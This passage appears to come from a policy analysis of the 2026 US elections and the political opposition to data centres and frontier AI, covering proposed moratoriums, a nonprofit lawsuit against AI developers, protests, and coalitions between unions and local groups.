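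Restrictions on data centres could still slow frontier AI, whatever voters intended, if enough places adopt them. Slade and colleagues suggest that moratoriums by new governors could threaten 41 per cent of the American data centres awaiting construction. A company short of computing power might delay a model or have less to spend on research, but it could also build in another state or country. A statewide moratorium that ends once legislators have protected electricity customers would not address fears of losing control of AI.

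At least 47 winning candidates for Congress had supported a federal moratorium on data centres, and 17 of them took a seat from the other party. Slade and colleagues do not report how many candidates took the same position and lost, so we can't tell whether it helped the winners. Forty-seven members are also far too few to pass a law in a Congress of 535, even if they all keep their promise and Trump is willing to sign the bill.

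Opponents of frontier AI have other evidence of public support, including polls on superintelligence and human control. But in Congress, they can cite the November results only as evidence that voters rejected data centres near their homes. They will have to make the case about AI development separately.

### Since the election

The first signs from the winners were cautious. Two days after his election, Crowley told AP he was discussing what to propose once in office. He mentioned making developers disclose their water and energy use, requiring community support for each project, and protecting other customers from the energy costs. AP's account did not include the call for a moratorium he had adopted during the campaign. Crowley may still propose one, but during the nuclear freeze campaign, politicians also accepted a popular demand and then looked for a milder version.

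Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, expects winners who promised moratoriums to want to deliver them.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which went further than anything on the ballot. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

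A lawsuit is a good option for a coalition that cannot agree on legislation, because the plaintiffs need to persuade a judge instead of a majority of legislators. But private plaintiffs who use California's main unfair-competition law generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is harder for a catastrophe that has not happened than for a higher electricity bill. Public Citizen had also been a partner in October's walkout, so at least one organisation moved from that event to a longer commitment.

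On 30 November protesters gathered at the Brooklyn office of Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, to oppose the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. A photograph of the protest accompanies Mills Rodrigo's article on unions and AI, but neither the caption nor the article explains what the bill would do or who organised the protest, so it is weak evidence about the AI opposition. Still, people were protesting against a leading Democrat within a month of his party's victory, whereas most Democrats in the antiwar movement had stopped protesting by 2009.

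In 2026, groups cooperated most successfully at the local level. Conserve Ohio worked across party lines, and according to Mahoney, Black Voters Matter organisers in northern Florida heard about utility bills and data centres at almost every door. In Joliet, Illinois, residents opposed data centres in an advisory vote after union members had urged the council to approve one.

National organisations worked together less. The populist right had no super PAC of its own, and its supporters took part mostly as voters. Construction unions kept fighting moratoriums. Mills Rodrigo argues that the labour movement cannot use the public's anger unless its unions agree or some defy the construction unions. The American Federation of Teachers, whose AI training academy takes money from AI companies, also helped fund Guardrails Alliance.
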